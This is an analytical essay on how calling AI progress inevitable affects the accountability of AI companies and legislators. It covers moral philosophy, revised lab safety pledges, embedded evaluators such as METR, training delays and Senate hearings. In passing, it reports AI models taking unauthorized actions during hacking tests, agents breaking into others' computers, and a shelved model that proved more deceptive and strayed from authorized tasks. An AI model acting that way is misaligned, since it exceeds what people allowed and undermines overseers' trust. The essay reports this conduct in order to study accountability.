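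AI executives who call their company responsible usually mean that it has a duty. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that the consulting firm Accenture would help evaluate its models. "The safety of our models remains our responsibility," the company wrote in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). In that sentence, Anthropic accepts the duty to keep its models safe without specifying whether anyone at the company would lose money or a job if they turned out to be unsafe.

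Calling an outcome inevitable weakens blame more than it weakens duty. It seems unfair to blame people for something nobody could have prevented, but a mayor who can't stop a hurricane still has to order an evacuation. Even if somebody is certain to build superintelligence, each company still has a duty to build its own models carefully and compensate the people it harms.

### Acting willingly when the outcome is fixed

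In *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argues against the intuitive view that people are morally responsible for an act only if they could have done something else. In his story, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing and has the power to control what Jones decides. Black would rather not interfere, so he will use that power only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones does it for his own reasons, and Black never intervenes.

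Jones could not have done otherwise, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been if Black had not been there. Frankfurt concluded that being unable to avoid an act excuses people only when that is the sole reason they did it.

That excuse doesn't apply to Amodei, because he also has positive reasons for building AI, such as its benefits. A chief executive who says a technology is coming anyway and that he is glad to be building it is in the same position as Jones.

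The best-known objection to Frankfurt, which David Widerker set out in 1995, concerns how Black knows what Jones is about to decide. If some earlier sign guarantees the decision, something had already determined it, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility won't agree that Jones is responsible. If the sign doesn't guarantee it, Jones could still decide otherwise, so he did have an alternative.

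The objection does not help AI companies much, because they have more freedom than Jones. No rival can make Anthropic train a model. At most, it is certain that somebody will train a similar one.

Failing to prevent something is different from doing it. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza describe a man who sees a child drowning and decides not to bother helping. Unknown to him, sharks would have stopped him from reaching the child. He is to blame for not trying, but not for failing to save the child, since he couldn't have. If an international pause on AI really is impossible, a government that never tried to negotiate one is in the same position. It isn't to blame for the race, but it is to blame for not trying, especially as it couldn't have known that negotiations would fail.

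How specifically we describe the outcome also matters. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's models took unauthorized actions while people were testing their hacking abilities. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the testers had deliberately turned off the models' usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Particular people set up these tests and could have set them up differently, though perhaps some AI somewhere was bound to misbehave in a test that year.

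### If we don't, someone worse will

Many people who do something harmful defend themselves by saying that someone else would have done it. Jonathan Glover (1975) examined this defence in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. The argument assumes that an act matters only for the difference it makes. If I refuse to work on a weapon, someone else will take the job and the weapon will exist anyway, so my refusal makes no difference and I have no reason to refuse.

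Glover took this seriously. He was unimpressed by people who avoid doing wrong themselves whatever happens to everybody else. But he pointed out that refusing can have side effects, such as encouraging other people to refuse, and that making a tiny difference is not the same as making none.

Glover illustrated the point about tiny differences with a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people are eating lunch, each from a bowl of a hundred beans. On the first raid, each bandit takes one villager's whole bowl. On the next, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No bandit makes a noticeable difference to any villager this time, but the villagers end up just as hungry. Glover concluded that we should count each bandit's share of the harm even when it is too small to notice. By the same reasoning, a lab bears a little responsibility if it brings dangerous AI forward by only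 a few days, and deserves a little credit if it delays it by as much.

The bean example doesn't refute the argument from replacement, however, because if one bandit stays at home and another takes his place, the villagers lose just as much. So it matters how likely a replacement is and how the replacement would behave.

In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley put numbers on this. Suppose things have an 80 per cent chance of going right if a careful company builds advanced AI quickly, but 60 per cent if anyone else does. He argued that it would then be a bad bet for the careful company to stop alone.

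His conclusion assumes that someone else will certainly build it. Let *s* be the chance that things go right if the careful company builds, *t* the chance if a rival does, and *r* the chance that a rival builds after the careful company stops. If nothing goes wrong when nobody builds, the chances of a good outcome are:

building: *s*

stopping: (1 − *r*) + *rt*

Stopping is better when *r* is below (1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *t*). With RogerDearnaley's figures, that threshold is 0.2 ÷ 0.4, or 50 per cent. If the company has overestimated its own care and *s* is really 65 per cent, the threshold rises to 87.5 per cent, and stopping is better unless a rival is almost sure to carry on. The case for building therefore depends heavily on how careful the company is, but the company makes that estimate itself, and several companies may each believe that they are the careful one.

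This calculation leaves out AI's benefits, which favour building. It also assumes that only one company builds, but several are building at once. If both companies build, either one's failure would be a catastrophe, and their chances of success are independent, then the chance that both succeed is 0.8 × 0.6, or 48 per cent. That is worse than the 60 per cent with the rival alone. The careful company reduces the risk of catastrophe only if its example raises the rival's chance of success above 75 per cent, since 0.8 × 0.75 is 0.6.

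The "Race to the Top" aims to influence other companies' practices. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He also admits that this influence is strongest when Anthropic leads, and that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

The best-known reply to the argument from replacement comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with small children and poor health, can't find work. A colleague offers him a job researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research more zealously. A utilitarian, who judges acts only by their results, would tell George to take it. Williams objected that this treats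 George as only a channel between other people's plans and the outcome. He argued that we are each specially responsible for what we ourselves do, and that a person loses his integrity if he drops his deepest commitments whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would produce better results.

The obvious objection is that George's integrity won't comfort the people who die from the weapons. This objection is strongest if George could slow the research a great deal and weakest if he would hardly affect it. Williams's reply also suits people better than companies, because it is easy to see what a chemist loses by abandoning his convictions but much harder to say what a corporation loses apart from its reputation. George would also have been useful mainly because he was reluctant, whereas Anthropic is more like a George who took the job and became the best chemist in the laboratory.

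### Many hands

When a large organisation does harm, it is hard to identify who was responsible. Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Blaming the leaders is simple, but they often didn't know about a decision or couldn't have changed it. If everyone is blamed, nobody in particular has to answer for the harm. Thompson preferred to ask whether each person contributed to the outcome, and whether they did so knowingly and freely. He didn't accept "someone else would have done it" as an excuse, because another person's willingness to do wrong doesn't cancel one's own contribution.

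But sometimes everyone in an organisation acts reasonably and the result is still terrible. Using Thompson's method, we may then find little fault with anyone. In *Responsibility Incorporated*, Philip Pettit (2007) argued that we should also hold the organisation itself responsible if it can form judgements and act on them. Companies can do both, so someone can sue or fine Anthropic without first finding a guilty employee.

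In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" AI's acceleration. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace. The signatories included Amodei, Pachocki, Safe Superintelligence head Ilya Sutskever and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

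In September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "We can't pause" because China wouldn't, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. People who run the labs had asked the government for help. They and Bessent may all have described the pressure accurately, but Thompson's questions still apply to each of them. Amodei can't negotiate with China, but he decides when Anthropic trains a model. Bessent doesn't control Chinese labs, but he belongs to a government that could propose a joint pause.

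### Actor, standard and consequence

A framing affects accountability by suggesting who should act, what standard outsiders can apply and who can impose consequences. The collective-choice and own-responsibility framings each have vague and specific versions that differ a great deal.

| Framing | Example | Who is to act | Standard | Who can impose consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inevitability | Bessent: "We can't pause" | Nobody, or a rival abroad | How well people prepared | Nobody, for the outcome itself |
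| Collective choice, no institution named | Amodei, September: "society must have a say" | Everybody | None yet | Nobody |
| Collective choice, institution named | Amodei, November: government should be able to block unsafe models | Legislators and an agency | The law | Voters, courts and the agency |
| Own responsibility, company's standard | The companies' safety policies | The company | Its current policy | Staff, customers and investors |
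| Own responsibility, outside standard | Amodei, November: companies should pay for harm caused by carelessness | The company | Reasonable care | Courts |

Critics suspect that "society must decide" names no one in particular. This is true of the sentence in Amodei's September essay about society having a say, because nobody could check on a given date whether society had had one. His November proposal, however, gives government the power to block both commercial releases and the training of models inside a company. *Pacing the Frontier* falls between the two, naming the US government but setting no date or danger level at which anyone should slow down.

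Naming an institution means less if the speaker then works against it. New York State Assembly member Alex Bores accused technology companies of a "long history" of saying one thing in public and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

A company can accept responsibility under a standard it doesn't control, which addresses the other suspicion, that "we are responsible" lets a company set its own standard and revise it. Amodei, quoted by Mowshowitz, says AI companies should be liable when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. Courts decide what care is reasonable. The weakness of liability is that it comes after the harm, and nobody could sue if a catastrophe destroyed the courts. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want regulation as well.

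### Safety pledges that companies rewrote

The companies' voluntary policies give much more support to the second suspicion. Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training a model that reached a certain level of capability unless it could be certain the model would be safe. In February 2026, as Semafor reported, it replaced that pledge with more flexible responses.

Anthropic's main reason was the argument from replacement. It wrote in the new policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, said in an interview quoted by Firstpost that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models".

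But Anthropic also wrote of this danger that "this situation has not yet arisen". It gave up the pledge because keeping it might be harmful later.

Another justification, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that the old policy created perverse incentives. A company that must stop when its model becomes dangerous has a reason to decide that the model isn't dangerous yet. That is a good objection to letting a company judge its own models, but one could answer it by having somebody else judge them instead of removing the obligation to stop.

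Anthropic also blamed the political climate, in which governments were putting competitiveness ahead of safety. No law was going to hold rivals to anything similar, which made the pledge harder for Anthropic to keep but also more valuable to the public.

Many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. In its defence, the company had always been free to revise the policy, and earlier versions warned that it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. But people make binding promises mainly for times when keeping them is hard. If the company can rewrite a pledge before such a time comes, readers should treat the pledge as a description of current plans.

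In the new policy, Anthropic separates what it will do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic itself decides which measures are its own responsibility and which are a collective choice.

Ten months earlier, OpenAI had written in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

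These conditions are better than none, and outsiders could at least check for a public admission. But OpenAI's leaders make the final decision after an internal advisory group makes recommendations, so the people who would benefit from an adjustment would also judge whether it was safe. If every developer had a similar clause, one careless release could lower standards across the industry, with each company staying a little above the worst.

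OpenAI keeps the framework separate from its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers legal requirements such as those of the European Union's AI Act. The company can change its own definition of a catastrophic risk but not the Act's requirements.

### Evaluators inside the company

Outsiders can hold a company to its standard only if they know what it is doing. On 15 October Anthropic said it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wanted to be "publicly accountable" but couldn't publish everything relevant, because some of it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive. The evaluators would instead see the evidence and report their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)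 reports that Anthropic gave the six employees company equipment and desks.

This conduct followed a public promise within about five weeks, and METR has been willing to criticize Anthropic. In May, before it had this access, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Among other problems, Anthropic had relied on a staff survey with a small sample and badly framed questions.

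In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold that Anthropic had set. Without METR's review, the public would have had only Anthropic's own assessment of whether its models had crossed it.

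However, Anthropic can remove non-public information from what METR publishes. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reasonable concern for a company that wants the field to slow down, but a company would also want to keep such information from its competitors, and readers can't tell which motive mattered more. METR was at least free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted information and whether METR's findings depended on it.

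Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026) answers no in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts staff from AI labs. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to decline the audit.

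Gyges is right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, which is backed by a regulator that can impose penalties. METR can only publish. Accountability requires explanation, judgement and consequences, and METR provides much of the first two. It could perhaps cause some consequences indirectly, because a company that expelled its evaluators after a bad report would have to explain why.

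Accenture's independence is less clear. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't depend financially or operationally on the company they evaluate. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and Accenture's business includes helping other companies use AI. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to pay for independent evaluation or what evaluators should be able to see.

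### Delays and a shelved model

Anthropic went further than its policy required when it delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The company had decided that the next generation needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, so it moved pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that no incident prompted the decision. Lotz reports that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models.

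Anthropic's slowdown fits poorly with both its own earlier position and its critics' view of the company. In February, Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind thought no single company could slow down without regulation, but nine months later Anthropic slowed down slightly without any. In June, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had dismissed Anthropic's call for a global mechanism to slow AI, saying of Amodei in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, "I think he wants to keep going full speed ahead."

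How far the delay refutes Giansiracusa depends on how much it slows AI. The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, less than 10 per cent of its length. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that the model behind this estimate probably understates the effect slightly. The effect seems to be small because Anthropic postponed one training run but not its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods with existing models, and the run that starts in January will benefit from what they learn.

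The 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research may matter more, if Anthropic keeps to it. Lifland expects that adopting it throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. During each wait, researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

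| Measure | Estimated delay | To what | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
| 14-day wait, throughout | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 14-day wait | 37 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60-day wait | 126 days | Superintelligence | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |

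Both sets of estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. Still, none is close to the "extra year or two" that Amodei said in September would greatly reduce the risk. By these estimates, even the wait he wants required by law would add only about four months.

The delay can be judged by what Anthropic does with it as well as by its length. Anthropic's stated purpose was to improve its model's alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, from theft. A thief who stole the weights could run the model without any of Anthropic's safeguards. If Anthropic achieves both aims by January, the delay will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost on schedule.

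Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked how anyone could tell a real pause from an ordinary gap between training runs. Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one group of models and planned to spend the next few weeks refining them. Outsiders can't rule this out because they haven't seen the original schedule. METR's staff might be able to if Anthropic showed them its plans from before the decision. A reader who defended Anthropic thought an employee would expose a fake pause, but that protects the public only if someone is willing to risk their job.

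In September, OpenAI's standards also led it to shelve the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks people had authorized.

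Cancelling a release weeks before launch is better evidence of a working standard than any policy document, because it costs money. A company can also raise its own standard as well as lower it, as Anthropic did when it raised its standard in November. But outsiders learn that a model failed only if the company or a journalist tells them, and they never learn how close the models that passed came to failing, so nobody outside could have complained if OpenAI had decided that a little more deception was acceptable.

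### Staff who left

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September rather than contribute to its race with OpenAI. "Neither company is acting responsibly," Coxon wrote. "They are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives."

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed about the danger but stayed at the company. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 per cent. He wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one.

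Coxon and Hubinger took opposite sides of George's choice. Neither disputes that the work is dangerous, but they seem to disagree about whether a worried person does more good inside the company or outside it. Hubinger's remark is also a useful check on his employer's claims. Two months later, Amodei wrote that people could make the risks "very small" with the right choices. Hubinger's and Amodei's statements could both be true if the right choices include some that nobody at Anthropic yet knows how to make.

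By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had left too and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra a few days earlier, which supports its reply but doesn't refute Robinson's criticism, because a company can make a good decision about one model and still have a bad culture.

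People who resign give something up, which makes their sincerity easier to believe. Their resignations are weaker evidence of how common their views are, since contented employees don't announce that they are staying. Resigning is also one of the few consequences anyone can impose on a company under its own standard, and it works only if the company has trouble replacing the people who leave.

### What made the companies act

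Amodei's statements and Anthropic's conduct changed in the same direction during 2026. The company dropped its pledge to pause a month after he called a substantial slowdown untenable, and it delayed a training run two months after he called for a slower pace. This order of events doesn't show that the way he framed AI determined what Anthropic did.

Some of the slowing came before the September essay. By 1 September Anthropic had paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, where they had to stay until their teams met set security criteria. OpenAI had also paused parts of its development. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry credited the pauses to *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' letter from July. But an online commentator known as Roon, widely believed to work at OpenAI, welcomed the pauses and added, "Next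 time let’s do it proactively before there’s any absurd loss of control events." Those events are a simpler explanation than the letter, since a company whose agents have just broken into someone else's computers already has a reason to pause and investigate.

The incidents probably also changed what Amodei wrote, since he named OpenAI's as one of his two reasons for wanting a slower pace. If so, the incidents caused both the words and the conduct. Coxon resigned the same week the September essay appeared, so the resignation could also have influenced it, although its proposals had probably been in preparation for more than a week.

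The November delay is harder to attribute to an incident, because Amodei says there wasn't one. He may have acted on what he had written in September. But Anthropic had also just raised $81 billion in the largest share offering on record, which made a few weeks' wait easier to afford, and a new Congress that might regulate AI was about to take office. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company, sometimes doesn't, and is sometimes forced to act by circumstances in ways outsiders can't easily see.

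Commitments that a company makes before it has to give anything up for them provide a better test. Amodei announced the 14-day wait before Anthropic had a new model to apply it to, and he specified how long it lasts and what it forbids. When the next frontier model finishes training, METR's staff could check whether anyone used it for capabilities research during the wait, and Anthropic would have to decide whether to let them publish what they found.

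## How lawmakers take up the framings

### Six hearings and three themes

Talk of inevitability would matter most if legislators came to believe it, because they can restrain a whole industry, while a company can restrain only itself. Policy uptake occurs when a claim or framing enters lawmakers' reasoning, bills or rules. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Rachel Leach looked for it in six AI hearings that a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the subcommittee, and Josh Hawley of Missouri was its senior Republican. Three hearings dealt with how to regulate AI, and the others with journalism, election deepfakes and the views of AI insiders.

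Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, then coded about 15 hours of testimony statement by statement, in passages of one to six lines. Three themes recurred: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies' AI upholds American values. Leach calls the last of these "AI nationalism".

The study gives no counts, so we don't know how common each theme was, and it mentions no second coder. It also overstates industry's dominance of the hearings. Leach writes that ten of sixteen participants were industry representatives, but the appendix lists 21 witnesses and places only eight of them solely in the technology industry. Three more, including Yoshua Bengio, combine industry with academia or research.

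Leach found that industry witnesses often treated AI's development as unavoidable and argued that laws to limit its spread were neither possible nor desirable. Leach also noticed that the industry contradicted itself by calling AI unstoppable but so fragile that anything beyond light regulation would stall it. Executives had argued similarly for the AOL merger, saying that convergence would happen anyway but also that it needed their deal.

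The race argument can resolve the contradiction, because AI could be unstoppable worldwide even if any one country's industry is easy to hold back. Altman said roughly this when Senator Peter Welch asked about the dangers of a new agency. He said one danger was that regulation could slow American companies enough for "China or somebody else" to advance faster.

### How two senators ruled out a pause

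Leach argues that the logic of inevitability shaped how senators saw their own role and led Blumenthal to conclude that nobody would pause AI. Readers can check the order of events in the official transcripts.

Altman testified at the first hearing, on 16 May 2023. When Senator Chris Coons asked whether developers should give AI models explicit values, Altman began by explaining why OpenAI releases models at all. He said that gradual release gives people and institutions time to adjust, while building a very powerful system in secret and "dropping it on the world all at once" would not go well. Leach reasonably calls this a false dichotomy, because both options assume that somebody builds the system. But Altman also proposed an agency to license powerful models, according to the record of the hearing, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He agreed with Senator Lindsey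 Graham that the agency should be able to take away a company's licence and put it out of business.

Near the end of the hearing, Hawley asked about an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Altman rejected a "calendar-clock pause". He asked what developers would do when the six months ran out, and said whether training goes ahead should depend on audits and safety standards. Christina Montgomery of IBM doubted that a pause was practical. Even Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had signed the letter, said he took it "spiritually, not literally".

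Blumenthal then warned against a "flat stop sign". "The world won't wait," he said, and mentioned adversaries who were moving ahead. Senator Cory Booker said more bluntly that "there will be no pause" because no enforcement body existed to impose one. Marcus agreed that a pause was unrealistic.

Blumenthal opened the next hearing, on 25 July, by calling AI "an inexorable flow of development" and adding, "We can condemn it, we can regret it, but it is real." He had read the witnesses' written testimony, but none of them had spoken yet, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record of that hearing, also titled *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). Later that day, in a passage Leach quotes, Blumenthal said of a pause, "I don't think it's going to happen," and compared AI to a gold rush with few law enforcers. Two of the three witnesses, Bengio and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, had signed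 the letter asking for a pause.

William Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, told the subcommittee on 12 September that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Leach quotes Dally first and the two senators after him, which makes it look as if they took up an industry phrase. But Dally can't have persuaded either of them, because he spoke seven weeks after Blumenthal had dismissed a pause and nearly four months after Booker had told the first hearing "there's no way to put this genie in the bottle".

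Leach's argument that senators repeated the industry's hopes about AI's benefits without its caveats has the same problem. Leach quotes Senator Dick Durbin on AI's enormous potential, but Durbin said this in his opening remarks, before Altman had testified. Blumenthal also first mentioned curing cancer before Altman's testimony, in his own opening remarks.

Altman could still have influenced Blumenthal and Booker, because both mentioned earlier private conversations with him. Blumenthal had other sources too. He told the first hearing that he had received many classified briefings on AI as a member of the Armed Services Committee, and that the threats from adversaries were urgent. The transcripts show that by the end of the first hearing both senators thought a pause was impossible, but not where they got the idea. Statements they made about AI before they met Altman would be better evidence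 of its source.

### Whether the belief made legislating easier

Leach also claims that assuming inevitability "makes the job of legislating easier", because legislators who think AI is unstoppable can ignore problems that would otherwise be hard to solve. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, made a similar argument as a witness before the senators, though Leach doesn't quote it. He urged them to "resist the idea that AI is inevitable". According to Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, Hartzog said that lawmakers who go straight to guardrails never ask whether particular AI systems should exist. He wanted them to prohibit emotion recognition, biometric surveillance in public spaces, predictive policing and social scoring.

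Blumenthal said he took the warning against half measures "very much to heart", then asked whether a licensing regime would be enough. That exchange supports Leach, since Blumenthal went straight back to guardrails. But on the same day, Senator Amy Klobuchar announced a bill with Hawley and others to ban deceptive AI-generated content in elections. Legislators can evidently think AI's development is unstoppable and still try to ban some of its uses.

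Blumenthal and Welch both treated AI's continuing advance as a reason to legislate. In the July speech where he called AI's development inexorable, Blumenthal proposed licences for high-risk development, outside audits, legal limits on some uses of AI, and an agency that would pay for research into countermeasures. In September, he described regulation as certain too, saying, "Make no mistake, there will be regulation" (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). Welch wanted a permanent agency because he had concluded that Congress could never keep up with the speed of technology.

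The belief did stop them from considering a general halt, and their reasoning was weak. Booker said no enforcement body existed, and Blumenthal said the gold rush had no rules. Both described an absence of law, which senators can change, at least for American companies. Marcus gave Booker a better answer when he said "there are more genies yet to come, from more bottles". Nobody can recall a published algorithm, but that doesn't settle whether anyone should train the next model.

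The industry witnesses didn't agree on how much control was possible either. Dally told the senators that no nation "controls a choke point to AI development". Altman had told them in May that the chip supply chain and the small number of competitive chips gave the United States power to set international standards. Dally's employer sells those chips, and the government had restricted the company's exports to China eleven months before he testified.

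The licensing framework that Blumenthal and Hawley wrote never became law, which can be explained without the inevitability framing. Durbin pointed out that the Senate's founders designed it to slow things down. Hawley complained in July of "absolutely zero movement" on bills about large technology companies, and several senators regretted failing to regulate social media. Congress had done very little about those companies, and this didn't depend on anyone claiming it was powerless.

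Blumenthal's own view was also less fixed than the pause remark suggests. At the last hearing, in September 2024, he took comfort from testimony that "the horse was not out of the barn", according to a Tech Policy Press transcript. He still spoke of a gold rush, but as a reason to act quickly.

### What legislatures proposed and passed

Lawmakers can try to stop AI development, slow it, make AI safer or soften its effects on people. The table sorts the main American measures by these aims, along with two proposals that Anthropic published in June 2026.

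| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main aim |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls on advanced chips, since 2022 | In force | Slow AI in China |
| Blumenthal–Hawley licensing framework, 2023 | Never became law | Make safer |
| California's SB 53, 2025 | Law | Make safer, through disclosure |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2025 | Law | Make safer, through disclosure |
| Federal moratorium on state AI laws, 2025 | Removed by the Senate | Restrain the states, not AI |
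| Illinois's SB 315, 2026 | Passed | Make safer, through disclosure |
| Anthropic's model-testing proposal, 2026 | Proposed | Make safer, with power to block a release |
| Anthropic's job-displacement framework, 2026 | Proposed | Cushion |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | Signed, voluntary | Make safer |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Introduced | Stop superintelligence and pause advanced AI |

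The three state laws rely mainly on transparency. As Amodei describes the approach, developers must disclose their safety procedures and tests and report critical safety incidents, so that later laws can target the dangers these reports reveal. Anthropic supported all three laws.

The 2025 moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing laws like these for ten years. The House of Representatives had put it in a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. If it had passed, the claim that AI's effects are inevitable would have become truer in one sense, because Congress had no comparable law of its own and companies would have faced fewer obstacles.

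Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The deadlines implement the Accord on Super Intelligence, voluntary commitments the companies signed with President Donald Trump on 29 September. In July 2023, Blumenthal called a similar set of White House commitments "unspecific and unenforceable". The new deadlines do more to make the commitments specific than to make them enforceable.

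The ban bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) objects that the bill's definitions cover AI that people already use. Casar has since prioritized a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

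If talk of inevitability made legislators give up on limiting AI, we would expect them to pass transparency laws and help for displaced workers instead. The AI laws in the table that passed are about disclosure, as expected, but none of the measures that took effect helps people who lose their jobs. The only measure in force that deliberately slows AI applies to China.

Transparency laws also have explanations that don't involve inevitability. Amodei writes that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form AI's risks would take, so a stricter law might have imposed pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. He adds that these modest measures "felt like all that was possible" because most policymakers still saw AI as an ordinary consumer technology. Disclosure laws also require little extra from a company that already publishes its safety policy.

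Sanders is the clearest case of a politician whose framing and remedy changed together. In October 2025 he described a transformed economy as certain and proposed a shorter working week to cushion the change. Eleven months later he was trying to ban superintelligence. But a person who thinks nobody can stop a technology has no reason to propose stopping it, so some agreement between framing and remedy is almost guaranteed. Proposals for limits short of a ban are more informative. Blumenthal and Amodei both called AI unstoppable and still asked for strict rules. Blumenthal wanted licences, and Amodei, who in June took AI's pace as given, wanted government to be able to block a model.

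### Race language and guardrails

Trump told the United Nations on 22 September 2026 that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for AI. *The AI extinction narrative is winning out* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a post from a White House account that said "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" In his UN speech, Trump also renamed the technology "Super Intelligence". Merchant points out that the old name was branding too. The computer scientist John McCarthy said he coined "artificial intelligence" when he was trying to get money for a summer study in 1956.

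The companies signed the accord with Trump a week after that speech. In early November Trump said, "I don't mind guardrails," provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Later that month he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

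These remarks are consistent if "guardrails" are limits that companies accept voluntarily and "regulation" is binding. The condition about China matters more than the choice of word, because it makes the case for a safety rule depend on the size of the American lead. A rule could be rejected however dangerous the technology was. A president who thought the danger came mainly from the technology would have to ask how much of the lead was worth giving up.

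The administration was less permissive in practice than in its public statements. In July, Axios reported that the government had publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines. But fears about cyberattacks had led it to restrict or delay access to new models twice that summer, first Anthropic's Fable and Mythos and then OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Officials admitted privately that a completely hands-off approach was untenable.

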